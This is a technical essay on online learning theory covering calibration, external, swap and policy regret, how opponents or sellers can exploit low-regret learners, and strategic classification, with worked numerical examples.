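Suppose half the nights are frosty, and the forecaster says 75% before every frost and 25% before every other night. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use these forecasts as an example of forecasts that have zero U-calibration error but are not calibrated. The grower uses the heater at 75% and the cloth at 25%, for an average cost of 0.2. Using the same option every night would have cost at least 0.3 on average, so external regret is −0.1. But the grower used the cloth only on nights without frost. Leaving the plants uncovered on those nights would have saved 0.1 each time, so swap regret is 0.05.

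Kleinberg and colleagues see a case for full calibration when someone with an interest in the user's actions controls the outcome, because the low swap regret it guarantees limits manipulation. They find that full calibration has no obvious advantage over U-calibration for forecasting the weather.

For any number of states, the Pólya urn gives low external regret to everyone who plays quantal best responses to it, because its forecast doesn't depend on the payoffs. But users who best respond exactly can lose every round of the guessing game. Protecting them requires randomizing the forecast itself.

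### Reducing every decision to thresholds

When there are only two states, a forecaster can cover every possible user by considering one simple kind of decision. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in the forecast $p$. A user who best responds always gets the highest of these lines:

$$G(p)=\max_a\big[(1-p)\,U(a,0)+p\,U(a,1)\big]$$

The graph of $G$ consists of straight pieces that meet where the best action changes. For the grower with three options, this happens at 1/6, where the cloth becomes worthwhile, and at 1/2, where the heater does. Counting costs as negative payoffs, we can write the same graph as a straight line plus two V shapes:

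$$G(p)=-0.15-0.5\,p+0.3\left|p-\tfrac16\right|+0.2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

Each V shape corresponds to a *threshold decision* with two actions. With a threshold of $v$, acting earns $\theta-v$ and not acting earns $v-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the state. The best response is to act when the forecast $p$ is above $v$, and its expected payoff is $|p-v|$.

The straight line has no effect on regret, because what it adds to the user's payoff depends only on the states and not on the forecasts. The grower's regret is therefore

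$$R=0.3\,R_{1/6}+0.2\,R_{1/2}$$

where $R_v$ is the regret of a user with threshold $v$. With the 75% and 25% forecasts, $R_{1/6}$ is 0 and $R_{1/2}$ is −0.5. This gives −0.1, the same as before.

The same decomposition works for any decision with two states. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the weights add up to at most 2, so no user's regret can be more than twice the highest regret of any threshold user. A forecaster who keeps regret low for every threshold user therefore keeps it low for all users with payoffs in this range.

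Kleinberg and colleagues' method, *ForecastHedge*, does this with a single random draw. Let $\bar\theta$ be the share of 1s so far. The forecast $p_t$ is at most $v$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-2\,(t-1)\,(v-\bar\theta)/\sqrt T\right)}$$

This is the probability with which Hedge would choose not to act in the decision with threshold $v$. Decision makers with different thresholds therefore all behave as if they were running Hedge, although each one only best responds to the same forecast. For example, if 60% of the bits were 1s in the first 512 rounds of a 1,024-round game, the next forecast is between 50% and 70% about 92% of the time.

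The expected U-calibration error is of order $1/\sqrt T$ per round, so users' per-round loss from the forecaster not knowing their payoffs goes to zero as $T$ grows. The proof assumes an oblivious opponent. Like the urn, ForecastHedge uses only the share of 1s, not their order.

### Switching without knowing the payoffs

Mohri and colleagues use threshold decisions to robustify a trained model for two states when the payoffs are unknown. Their Algorithm 3 imagines a user at each threshold $0, 1/T, 2/T,\dots,1$. After each round, it calculates the external regret each of them would have from best responding to the model's forecasts. If the highest regret after $t$ rounds exceeds

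$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N t^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

the algorithm switches permanently to the urn. Here $N=T+1$ is the number of thresholds, $\delta=T^{-(1+\alpha)}$ is the allowed chance of a false switch, and $c$ is a constant.

If the states come from the model, a fixed action can beat the best response only by chance. Checking a thousand thresholds instead of one makes such a chance win more likely, but accounting for this adds only a logarithmic term to the limit. The robustified model therefore stays very close to the original in TV distance, as with Algorithm 1.

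Before a switch, every threshold user has low regret, so every other user does too. After it, quantal best responses to the urn keep regret low for everyone. Adding the regret from before and after the switch bounds each user's total regret, provided the urn resets its counts at the switch. If it kept its old counts, an urn full of 0s could predict a later run of 1s badly, and this step of the proof would fail.

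Two other details in the paper need repair. Theorem 8.4, which states the guarantee, omits a factor of $1/\sqrt T$, as Theorem 3.1 does. The proof also wrongly assumes that moving a threshold to the nearest grid point never changes a user's payoff by much. If a forecast lies between the threshold and the grid point, the move reverses the user's action. Rounding forecasts to values halfway between the grid points would solve this.

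Mohri and colleagues don't give a value for $c$, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the limit for a particular game. If $c$ were 1, the limit after 1,024 rounds with $\alpha=1$ would be 0.18. Other users can have twice the regret of threshold users, so their regret would only be guaranteed to be at most about 0.37, before counting what the urn adds.

Protecting everyone can also hurt users who were doing well. With the frost forecasts of 0% and 100%, users with thresholds near zero have a regret of almost 0.2, so in a long enough game the algorithm switches to the urn. If frosty nights come in random order, the guesser's success rate then falls from 80% to about 50%. The algorithm would switch even if nobody with such a low threshold used the forecast. Changing the announced probabilities to 20% and 80% would have protected the grower without lowering the guesser's success rate.

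### Low swap regret for everyone

Calibration gives every user low swap regret, but Roth and Shi show that a weaker condition is enough. For each action a user takes, the forecasts only need to be right on average over all the rounds in which the user took that action. The 30% forecasts and the 40% forecasts don't need to be correct separately if both lead to the same action. With two states, the forecasts that lead to a given action form an interval, so the forecaster only has to be right on average over the rounds whose forecasts fall in each interval.

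Hu and Wu go further and remove the dependence on the number of actions. They start from the observation that a forecasting error harms a user only if it changes the user's action. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are 2 percentage points too high. The calibration error is 0.02. For a threshold user, only about 2% of forecasts fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and each of these causes a small loss, so the average loss is below 0.001.

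With three states, a forecast has two free numbers (the third probability follows from them), and the forecasts that lead to an action form a polygon instead of an interval. Roth and Shi require forecasts to be right on average over every convex shape, which takes exponential computing time. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) uses triangles instead, since any polygon can be cut into triangles. For a user with $k$ actions, the number of triangles needed grows only in proportion to $k$.

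The table compares how swap regret per round falls as the number of rounds grows. It leaves out logarithms and constants, including factors that depend only on the number of states.

| Work | States | Swap regret per round | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Shi | 2 | $k/\sqrt T$ | Users best respond |
| Hu and Wu | 2 | $1/\sqrt T$ | Users best respond, with any number of actions |
| Roth and Shi | 3 | $k/T^{3/8}$ | Users best respond; exponential computing time |
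| Rivkin and colleagues | 3 | $\sqrt{k/T}$ | Users best respond; polynomial computing time |
| Roth and Shi | 4 or more | $1/T^{1/3}$ | Users respond smoothly; forecaster knows a limit on $k$ |
| Rivkin and colleagues | 4 or more | $\sqrt{k/T}$ | Users best respond; forecaster knows a limit on $k$; very slow |

Halving the regret takes 4 times as many rounds when regret shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, about 6 times as many at $T^{-3/8}$, and 8 times as many at $T^{-1/3}$. For three states, Rivkin and colleagues' bound matches, up to logarithmic factors, the guarantee a single user could get from Blum and Mansour's method, which requires knowing that user's payoffs.

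### The cost of more states

Full calibration becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With $d+1$ states, the number of rounds that Foster and Vohra's method needs for a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d+2}$. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds with two states, 10,000 with three and 100 billion with ten. In a newer method, the number of rounds doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states, but it does grow exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that some exponential growth as $\varepsilon$ shrinks is unavoidable when there are many states.

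The methods that target swap regret directly need fewer rounds but enormous computation. For three states and $T$ rounds, Rivkin and colleagues' method takes time polynomial in $T^8$ to compute each forecast, and $T^8$ is already $10^{24}$ for a game of 1,000 rounds. Their method for more states considers every way that a user's payoffs could divide up the possible forecasts. With four states and three actions, they count roughly $T^{27}$ of these divisions, or $10^{81}$ for the same game. They call finding an efficient method for many states a central open question.

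They also give evidence that the dependence on $k$ is hard to remove. With more than two states, a bound that fell as a fixed power of $T$ for any number of actions would lead to a calibration method much faster than any known.

Low external regret is easier to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method for $m$ states under which each user's expected regret is of order $m/\sqrt T$. But the reduction to threshold decisions no longer works when there are more than two states. Forecasts can be well calibrated for each state separately and still cause some user high regret, and with four or more states, no family of simple decisions with a fixed number of parameters can represent all the others. Mohri and colleagues therefore prove their result for unknown payoffs only in the two-state case.

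Algorithm 1 extends to any number of states if the forecaster has a list of possible payoff functions. The forecaster runs its test for every function on the list and switches to the urn as soon as any test triggers a switch. With 1,000 functions, a false switch is at most 1,000 times as likely as with one. In a game of 1,024 rounds, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 more than offsets this increase and raises the final threshold only from 0.35 to 0.42.

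In principle, the list could be a fine grid that approximates every payoff function with a given number of actions, if users play quantal best responses. But for three actions, four states and a million rounds, a grid with steps of one millionth would contain more than $10^{75}$ functions.

The forecasters in the table use only past states and their own past forecasts, and they don't try to preserve a trained model's accuracy. Mohri and colleagues' switching rules do preserve accuracy but control only external regret. Even with two states, none of these papers shows how to give every user low swap regret while keeping a trained model's forecasts nearly unchanged on ordinary data.

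## Can an opponent still profit from a low-regret decision maker?

In a zero-sum game, the opponent can gain only what the decision maker loses, so the opponent's average payoff can't exceed the value of the game by more than the decision maker's average regret. In other games, the opponent can gain without taking anything from the decision maker, so it may make a large profit in every round even when the decision maker has low external regret.

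### Small profits in zero-sum games

Over 1,024 rounds of the guessing game, an opponent who alternates between 1 and 0 gains about half the regret that the bound for tuned Hedge allows.

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask how much of the regret allowance an opponent can collect in zero-sum games against a follow-the-regularized-leader rule, such as Hedge, with a constant learning rate $\lambda$. The bound on the rule's total regret has one term proportional to $1/\lambda$ and another proportional to $\lambda T$. An opponent who knows the payoffs and the learner's rule has a way to collect each term.

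The opponent's first option is to play the same safe strategy in every round. The learner starts without knowing which of its actions are bad against that strategy, and loses points until it drops them. The opponent's total gain is of order $N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of bad actions. In the guessing game, an opponent who flips fair coins gains nothing, because both guesses are equally good against coin flips. If the game had a third guess that never scored, the same opponent would win about 4 points from tuned Hedge over 1,024 rounds.

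The other way to profit is to alternate between two strategies whose average is safe, which earns the opponent a total of order $\lambda T$. When the learning rate $\lambda$ is about $1/\sqrt T$, as is usual, both gains are of order $\sqrt T$. The regret bound is also of order $\sqrt T$, so the opponent can gain as much as the bound allows, up to a constant factor.

That constant can be extremely small. For random payoffs with ten actions on each side, the theorem about alternating play covers about 99% of games but guarantees a gain of less than a trillionth of $\lambda T$. The actual gain can be much larger, as in the guessing game.

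Real learners often work from noisy estimates of past payoffs and lower their learning rate over time. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that these conditions can limit an opponent with a fixed strategy to a constant total gain, however long the game lasts. But an opponent who varies their play can still gain a total of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds when the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, even without seeing the noise.

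One method exploits how the learner divides its play among equally good actions. Suppose a correct guess of 1 is worth 2 points and a correct guess of 0 is worth 1. If the opponent sends a 1 a third of the time, both guesses earn 2/3 on average, so Hedge tends to split its guesses evenly. The safe strategy guesses 1 only a third of the time. Because Hedge guesses 1 more often than that, the opponent can profit by sending slightly more 0s, as long as the change is small enough to keep Hedge near an even split.

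Noise weakens alternating play in one case, when errors accumulate from round to round and the learning rate falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. The learner can then almost always choose one action and barely react to the opponent. In the guessing game with a learning rate that falls like $t^{-1/4}$, this noise reduces the opponent's total gain from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $\sqrt T$. In all these cases, the gain per round tends to zero.

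### The value of committing first

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent may gain by committing to a strategy. Suppose the opponent announces a randomized strategy and sticks to it, and the learner best responds. The *Stackelberg value* $V$ is the most the opponent can earn on average this way, if the learner breaks ties in the opponent's favor. In a zero-sum game, $V$ equals the ordinary value of the game.

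Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any low-regret learner, without announcing anything. The opponent plays the Stackelberg strategy in every round, with a slight change that makes the desired response better than every other action by some margin $m$. Each round in which the learner does something else then adds at least $m$ to its expected regret, so a total regret of 20 allows at most $20/m$ such rounds. (The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.)

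An opponent is not always guaranteed the Stackelberg value when it faces several low-regret learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the opponent earns less. The opponent can still secure a related benchmark in which the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium, where their actions may be coordinated as if by a shared signal.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

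The opponent can do much better than $V$ against some low-regret learners. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where each cell lists the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, and $e$ is a small positive number.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, $e$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent can profit only if the learner plays R while the opponent plays Down more than half the time. But a learner who knew the opponent had committed to such a strategy would play M, giving the opponent a payoff of −2.

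The opponent can do better against a *mean-based* learner, which mostly plays whichever action has the best past average. If an action's total payoff is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, the learner plays it with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ tends to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Hedge is mean-based. Over 10,000 rounds of this game, tuned Hedge plays an action with probability at most 1.2% when that action is 300 points behind.

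The opponent plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second half.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $T/2$ | Up | L | 0 | $e$ |
| Next $eT/2$ | Down | L | 0 | −1 |
| Last $(1-e)T/2$ | Down | R | 2 | 0 |

In the first half, L builds up a small lead over R, and M falls $T/2$ points behind R. Once the opponent switches to Down, L soon loses its lead and the learner moves to R. M is now the best action, but making up for its earlier losses takes the whole second half.

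The opponent earns $1-e$ per round on average, and the learner earns 0. Always playing M or always playing R would also have earned the learner 0, and always playing L would have earned less, so the learner has no external regret. But if it had played M every time it played R, it would have gained a point in each of those rounds. Its swap regret is therefore $(1-e)/2$, or about one half.

(Deng and colleagues set $e=\sqrt\gamma$, so the payoffs in their game change with its length. A fixed $e$ avoids this and costs the opponent only $e$ per round.)

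Real Hedge changes actions gradually, so the opponent earns slightly less. With $e=0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, the opponent earns about 7,850 points from tuned Hedge, which has an external regret of only 0.003 per round but a swap regret of about 0.40. A decision maker who gives quantal best responses to the Pólya urn is also mean-based, and the opponent would earn about 8,700 points from them. The opponent can use the same plan against a model that Algorithm 1 has switched to the urn.

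*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) uses a linear program to find the most an opponent could earn if the learner's only guarantee is zero external regret. In this game, that maximum is $2(1+e)/(2+e)$, or about 1.05 for $e=0.1$, so the simple plan earns close to the maximum. In other games, an opponent may be able to reach the maximum only against a learner that uses a particular low-regret rule.

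Finding the best plan is harder in general. A mean-based learner's next action depends only on the running total of payoffs for each action, so the opponent has to steer those totals along a profitable path. Deng and colleagues leave open how to compute the best path, and they consider only opponents who fix their strategy in advance.

### How low swap regret limits the opponent

Deng and colleagues also prove that if the learner has low swap regret, no opponent can average much more than $V$. For each learner action $a$, let $n_a$ be the number of rounds in which the learner plays it, $\alpha_a$ the mix of actions the opponent plays in those rounds, and $g_a$ the most the learner could have gained per round by switching from $a$ to another action. Then total swap regret is $\sum_a n_a g_a$.

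If $g_a=0$, then $a$ is a best response to $\alpha_a$. The opponent could have obtained the same response by committing to $\alpha_a$, so the average payoff in those rounds is at most $V$. If $g_a$ is small but positive, $\alpha_a$ must be close to some strategy to which $a$ is a best response, because payoffs change in proportion to the opponent's probabilities. The opponent's average payoff in those rounds is then at most $V+C g_a$, where $C$ depends only on the game. If $a$ is never a best response, $g_a$ can't be small, and the same kind of limit holds with a large enough $C$. Adding up the rounds gives

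$$\text{opponent's average payoff}\ \le\ V+C\,R_{\text{swap}}$$

(The published proof assumes that the positive values of $g_a$ stay above some fixed minimum, but they could shrink as the game gets longer. The version here doesn't need that assumption.)

In the example, $C$ is 2. If the opponent plays Down in a share $q$ of the rounds in which the learner plays R, the opponent earns an average of $4q-2$ in those rounds, and the learner would gain half that, $2q-1$, by switching to M. An opponent can therefore earn at most 0.02 per round against a learner with swap regret of 0.01.

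Low external regret is enough if the learner has only two actions. Replacing one action with the other whenever it was played then amounts to playing the other throughout. Neither of the two possible replacements can therefore gain more than the external regret, so swap regret is at most twice external regret. Ordinary Hedge is enough to protect against this kind of manipulation if a wholesaler only decides each day whether to order a standard crate of fish, but it may not be if the wholesaler chooses among three crate sizes.

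### Luring a buyer with free items

Auctions are a practical reason to worry about mean-based learners. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who follows a low-regret rule. It cites earlier evidence that most bidders in Bing's advertising auctions behave much like low-regret learners.

In the example, the item's value to the buyer varies randomly each round. It is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 1/2. A seller who sets a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn that amount.

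The buyer knows the item's current value and runs a separate copy of a mean-based rule for each value. The seller accepts bids of 0 or 1, and only a bid of 1 wins the item. The item is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

When the value is 1, the buyer can bid 1 throughout without losing money. When the value is 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second, so the total from bidding 1 stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps bidding. When the value is 1/4, each purchase gains 1/4 in the first half and loses 3/4 afterward, so the buyer stops two thirds of the way through the game.

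The seller therefore sells in every round between $T/2$ and $2T/3$, and in about half the rounds after that, all at a price of 1. Total revenue is $T/6+T/6=T/3$, a third more than the best fixed price earns. With more bid options and carefully timed price changes, the seller can collect almost $T/2$, nearly the item's entire value to the buyer. The seller can set all the prices before the game and doesn't need to know how often each value comes up.

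Braverman and colleagues argue that the buyer has a reason to keep paying 1 for something worth 1/2, since it cannot know whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. A rule that gave up after a few bad rounds could have high regret if the free items came back.

Low swap regret over bids wouldn't solve this problem. The buyer has only two bids at each value, so low external regret already implies low swap regret. At each value, the seller earns no more than they could from a buyer known to have that value. But the seller doesn't observe the value, and a single fixed price can't earn as much from all three values. The buyer also needs to compare play across values. With a value of 1/2, the buyer breaks even over the game, but copying the bids made at a value of 1/4 would have earned 1/6 per round. Braverman and colleagues construct a rule that also has low regret compared with playing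 as if the value were lower. No seller can earn more than 1/4 per round against this rule in the long run.

A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth, but this only partly protects the buyer. Suppose the seller always charges 1/2 for a bid of 1/2, but rejects bids of 1/4 for the first third of the game and then accepts them at a price of 1/4. A buyer who never overbids pays $7T/24$ in total, which is less than $T/3$ but still more than $T/4$. When the value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 until the end, because the total payoff from bidding 1/4 doesn't catch up until then.

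Competition doesn't necessarily protect buyers either. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) describes an auction that earns the seller almost as much as the item is worth to the buyer who values it most in each round, if all the buyers are mean-based and willing to overbid. This is harder than with one buyer, because the seller has to use the bids to learn who values the item most while still charging the winner nearly all of that value.

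### Opponents who have to learn about the learner

These plans assume that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. An opponent who doesn't know them can try a strategy, wait for the learner to settle on a response, and then try another. This is very slow against a mean-based learner. If the learner has faced one strategy for 1,000 rounds, the opponent may need to play another for about as long before the new best response has the highest running total. If each test has to be as long as all the earlier rounds together, the game doubles in length with every test, and 20 tests make it about a million times as long.

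*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* gives an example in which an opponent facing a mean-based learner needs exponentially many rounds, in the number of actions, to learthe Stackelberg strategy. Against any learner with low swap regret, the opponent needs only polynomially many. So although low swap regret limits the opponent's profit, it can make the Stackelberg strategy easier to find.

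An opponent with a good model of the learner may be able to skip most of the tests. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of advice: a simulator that predicts the learner's next move, and a prediction of the learner's payoffs. The paper proves that in a broad class of games, an opponent with an accurate enough simulator can find a nearly optimal commitment in a polynomial number of rounds, including those played against the simulator.

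The advice may be wrong, and small errors can be costly. In one of their examples, the opponent has a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky action that earns 1 if the learner cooperates and −10 otherwise. The learner cooperates only if the opponent plays safe at least two thirds of the time, so the Stackelberg value is 1/3. If the advice puts the threshold at 70%, the opponent earns 0.3 by following it. If the advice puts it at 60%, the learner doesn't cooperate and the opponent loses 4 per round. (The paper prints the learner's payoffs with the rows and columns swapped.)

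With two actions on each side, the opponent can check the advice by playing safe slightly more often and then slightly less often than it recommends. If the learner responds differently in the two cases, the threshold lies between those two frequencies. No test this easy works for larger games in general. Handina and colleagues prove that no method can always earn close to the Stackelberg value when a payoff prediction is accurate and also guarantee the opponent low regret when it isn't. An opponent who exploits a learner using an unverified model may therefore have to give up protection against being exploited.

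Sometimes the player steering the learner has good intentions. Handina and colleagues test their method in a simulated game where park rangers use predicted payoffs to plan patrols against elephant poachers, who are the low-regret learners. The rangers did better by using the predictions when they were accurate, and fell back on a low-regret rule when they weren't.

### Misleading one's own agent

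Users can also manipulate their own low-regret agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their goals into automated agents, such as advertisers who tell a bidding program what a click is worth. The agents then play a repeated game and minimise regret for the goals they were given. Users can often gain by misreporting their goals, even though truthful reporting seems the obvious choice.

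In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost to their agents, each agent learns to produce 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028 per round. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4 and the other firm's agent cuts back to 1/8. The firm that lied earns 1/32, or about 0.031, while the other earns 1/64.

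The false report gives the firm the same profit as if it had publicly committed to producing 1/4, its best possible commitment. Its agent now has a regret of 1/256 per round, measured by the true cost, because producing 3/16 would have been more profitable against a rival who makes 1/8. The firm still earns more than it would with no regret, because the agent's high output makes the rival cut back.

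If both firms choose their reports strategically, they each report 2/5, produce 1/5 and earn only 1/50. But Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which both users end up better off when both misreport. The incentive to misreport depends on the rules of the game. In a companion paper on auctions between two such agents, they find that users prefer to report truthfully when the winner pays their own bid, but gain by misreporting when the winner pays the second-highest bid. This is the opposite of the result for human bidders, for whom the second-price auction is the one that encourages truthful bidding.

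### Choosing between the two guarantees

Low external regret protects the learner's payoff. In the game with Up and Down, the learner could guarantee itself at most 0, by always playing R, and it earned 0. Low swap regret would have stopped the opponent from earning nearly 1 per round, but it wouldn't have raised the learner's guaranteed minimum. The opponent could instead play Down just under half the time, which leaves both players with about 0.

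A decision maker who cares only about a minimum payoff can therefore settle for low external regret. Low swap regret matters when the opponent's gain is a problem, as when a rival firm could use the profit to expand. Low swap regret also gives the opponent less reason to steer the decision maker with an elaborate strategy, since a fixed one would earn about as much. If the decision maker also has private information that changes from round to round, like the buyer's value in the auction, they need a guarantee that also compares how they play under different private information.

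Mohri and colleagues' definition of a low-regret model requires only low external regret. With two actions, that is enough to limit both the decision maker's loss and the opponent's gain. With three or more actions, a decision maker who wants to limit the opponent's gain needs something stronger, such as Blum and Mansour's conversion or forecasts designed to give users low swap regret.

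## Does low regret help when people respond to the decision rule itself?

External regret does not account for people reacting to how the decision maker plays. When they do react, a rule with low external regret can settle on the worse of two options.

### Always defecting against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a decision maker plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

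| Decision maker's play | Total payoff | Best fixed action against the same moves | External regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | Defect, for 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | Defect, for 500 | 2 |

The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Tit-for-tat defected in those 99 rounds, so cooperating against the same moves would have earned only 3 in total. External regret is therefore zero, even though always cooperating would have led tit-for-tat to cooperate too and earned 1.96 more per round.

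Every low-regret rule has this problem. Whatever the partner does in a round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so a decision maker with an external regret of 0.01 can cooperate in at most 1% of rounds. A better predictor doesn't help, because defecting is the best response to any forecast of the partner's next move when the calculation leaves out how the current choice affects later moves.

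### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues define policy regret to include the partner's reaction. Let $U_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$, which may now depend on earlier actions. Then

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\max_a\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

For the player who always defects, this is $3-1.04=1.96$. They also point out that a rule can get low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Always defecting does this because it makes tit-for-tat defect, and cooperating does badly against a partner who defects.

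No decision rule can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent who bases all later rewards on the first action. Suppose the decision maker starts with action $y$ with probability $p$, and the opponent gives a reward of 0 in every later round if the first action was $y$ and 1 if it wasn't. The decision maker earns about $1-p$ per round on average, but always playing a different action would have earned 1. With two actions, one of them has a probability of at least one half in the first round, so the opponent can always cause a policy regret of at least about one half per round. External regret is zero, because both actions earn the same reward in any given round.

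An opponent can also cause high policy regret without permanently punishing a player for its first move. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that copies the calculations of Exp3, the standard method for bandit feedback, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would give it. Exp3 comes to choose all actions about equally often, so with two actions its loss is about one half per round. If the player had always chosen the same action, its loss per round would have shrunk toward zero.

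The solution is to assume that the opponent has a limited memory. If payoffs depend only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions, the decision maker can repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and treat the batch as a single round. The previous batch affects only the first $m$ rounds, so the batch's average payoff is close to the payoff the decision maker would get by always playing that action.

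Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round. In batches of 25 rounds, cooperating earns at least 2.88 per round and defecting at most 1.16, so a learner that compares batches learns that cooperating earns more. If Exp3 chooses the action for each batch over 10,000 rounds, the bound on policy regret is about 0.62 per round, so the decision maker earns at least 2.38 per round on average, compared with about 1 for a rule with low external regret. The bound falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

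*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a rule with low policy regret must also have low external regret. Against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, it need not, because earning close to 3 per round requires cooperating almost all the time, which has an external regret of almost 2.

### Applicants who change their answers

A lender deals with a stream of new people rather than one partner, but those people may all react to the lender's rule. Suppose people with credit scores of 60 or more repay their loans and others don't, and anyone can raise their score by up to 5 points without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender approves everyone with a score of 60 or more, people with scores of 55 to 59 raise them to 60 and get loans they won't repay. If the cutoff is 65, people with scores of 60 to 64 can raise them to 65, but someone with a 59 can't get past 64, so the lender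 approves everyone who will repay and no one else.

Researchers call this problem *strategic classification*. A classifier is a rule that approves or rejects each applicant based on their features, such as income and credit score. Applicants change their features to get approved, but the correct decision for each applicant stays the same.

The natural benchmark is *Stackelberg regret*, named after games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Let $r_t(h)$ be the features that applicant $t$ reports when the lender publishes classifier $h$, and let $\ell_t(h,r)$ be 1 if $h$ makes a mistake on report $r$ and 0 otherwise. If the lender publishes $h_t$ in round $t$, then

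$$R_{\text{Stack}}=\frac1T\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\big(h_t,r_t(h_t)\big)-\min_h\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\big(h,r_t(h)\big)\right]$$

External regret would use $r_t(h_t)$ in the second sum too, so it tests every alternative on reports that applicants made for a different classifier.

The impossibility result for policy regret doesn't apply to Stackelberg regret if each applicant responds only to the current classifier, because an early mistake then can't affect later applicants.

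### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) proves that low external regret and low Stackelberg regret can be impossible to achieve together. Its example has two classifiers and four kinds of applicants. Each applicant has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and can shift the point $(x_1, x_2)$ by a distance of at most 0.1. Classifier A approves if $x_1+x_2\ge1$, and classifier B approves if $x_2\le0.5\,x_1+0.25$.

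| Original features | Share of applicants | Deserves approval? | If the lender publishes A | If the lender publishes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5) | 5% | No | Moves and gets approved | Moves and gets approved |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 15% | No | Gets approved without moving | Moves and gets approved |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 5% | Yes | Gets approved without moving | Is too far away |
| (0.65, 0.3) | 75% | Yes | Moves and gets approved | Gets approved without moving |

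The lender makes mistakes on 20% of applicants with A and 25% with B, so A is better. But external regret compares the two classifiers on the same reports:

| Reports | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B |
|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 20% | 5% |
| Made for B | 90% | 25% |

B looks better on both sets of reports, just as defecting looks better against either move in the prisoner's dilemma. The 5% figure is misleading because when the lender publishes A, the applicants at (0.6, 0.6) have no reason to move, and B would narrowly reject them there. If the lender published B instead, these applicants would move slightly and be approved.

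If the lender publishes A in a share $s$ of the rounds, its expected external regret is at least $0.15\,s$ and its Stackelberg regret is $0.05\,(1-s)$. For any $s$, at least one of the two is 0.0375 or more. A lender who ran Hedge on the reports would settle on B and make one extra mistake for every 20 applicants, a small loss that continues for as long as the lender uses Hedge.

### Learning from altered reports

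To keep Stackelberg regret low, the lender has to estimate how applicants would have responded to classifiers it didn't publish, without seeing the applicants' original features. Chen and colleagues do this by using the limit on how far applicants can move their features. If an applicant can move by at most 0.1, their original features are within 0.1 of their report, and any other report they could have made is within 0.2 of it. A classifier whose boundary is more than 0.2 from the report would have classified all of these possible reports the same way, so the lender knows whether that classifier would have been right.

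Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, object that in bad cases the regret bound for this method can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They assume instead that the lender knows which changes each applicant can make. In each round, the lender draws a classifier at random and reveals it before the applicant responds.

Their method relies on applicants changing their features only to get approved. If the lender rejects someone, that person must have reported their original features. The same is true if the lender approves everyone, because then nobody needs to change their features. In either case, the lender can work out what every classifier on its list would have done.

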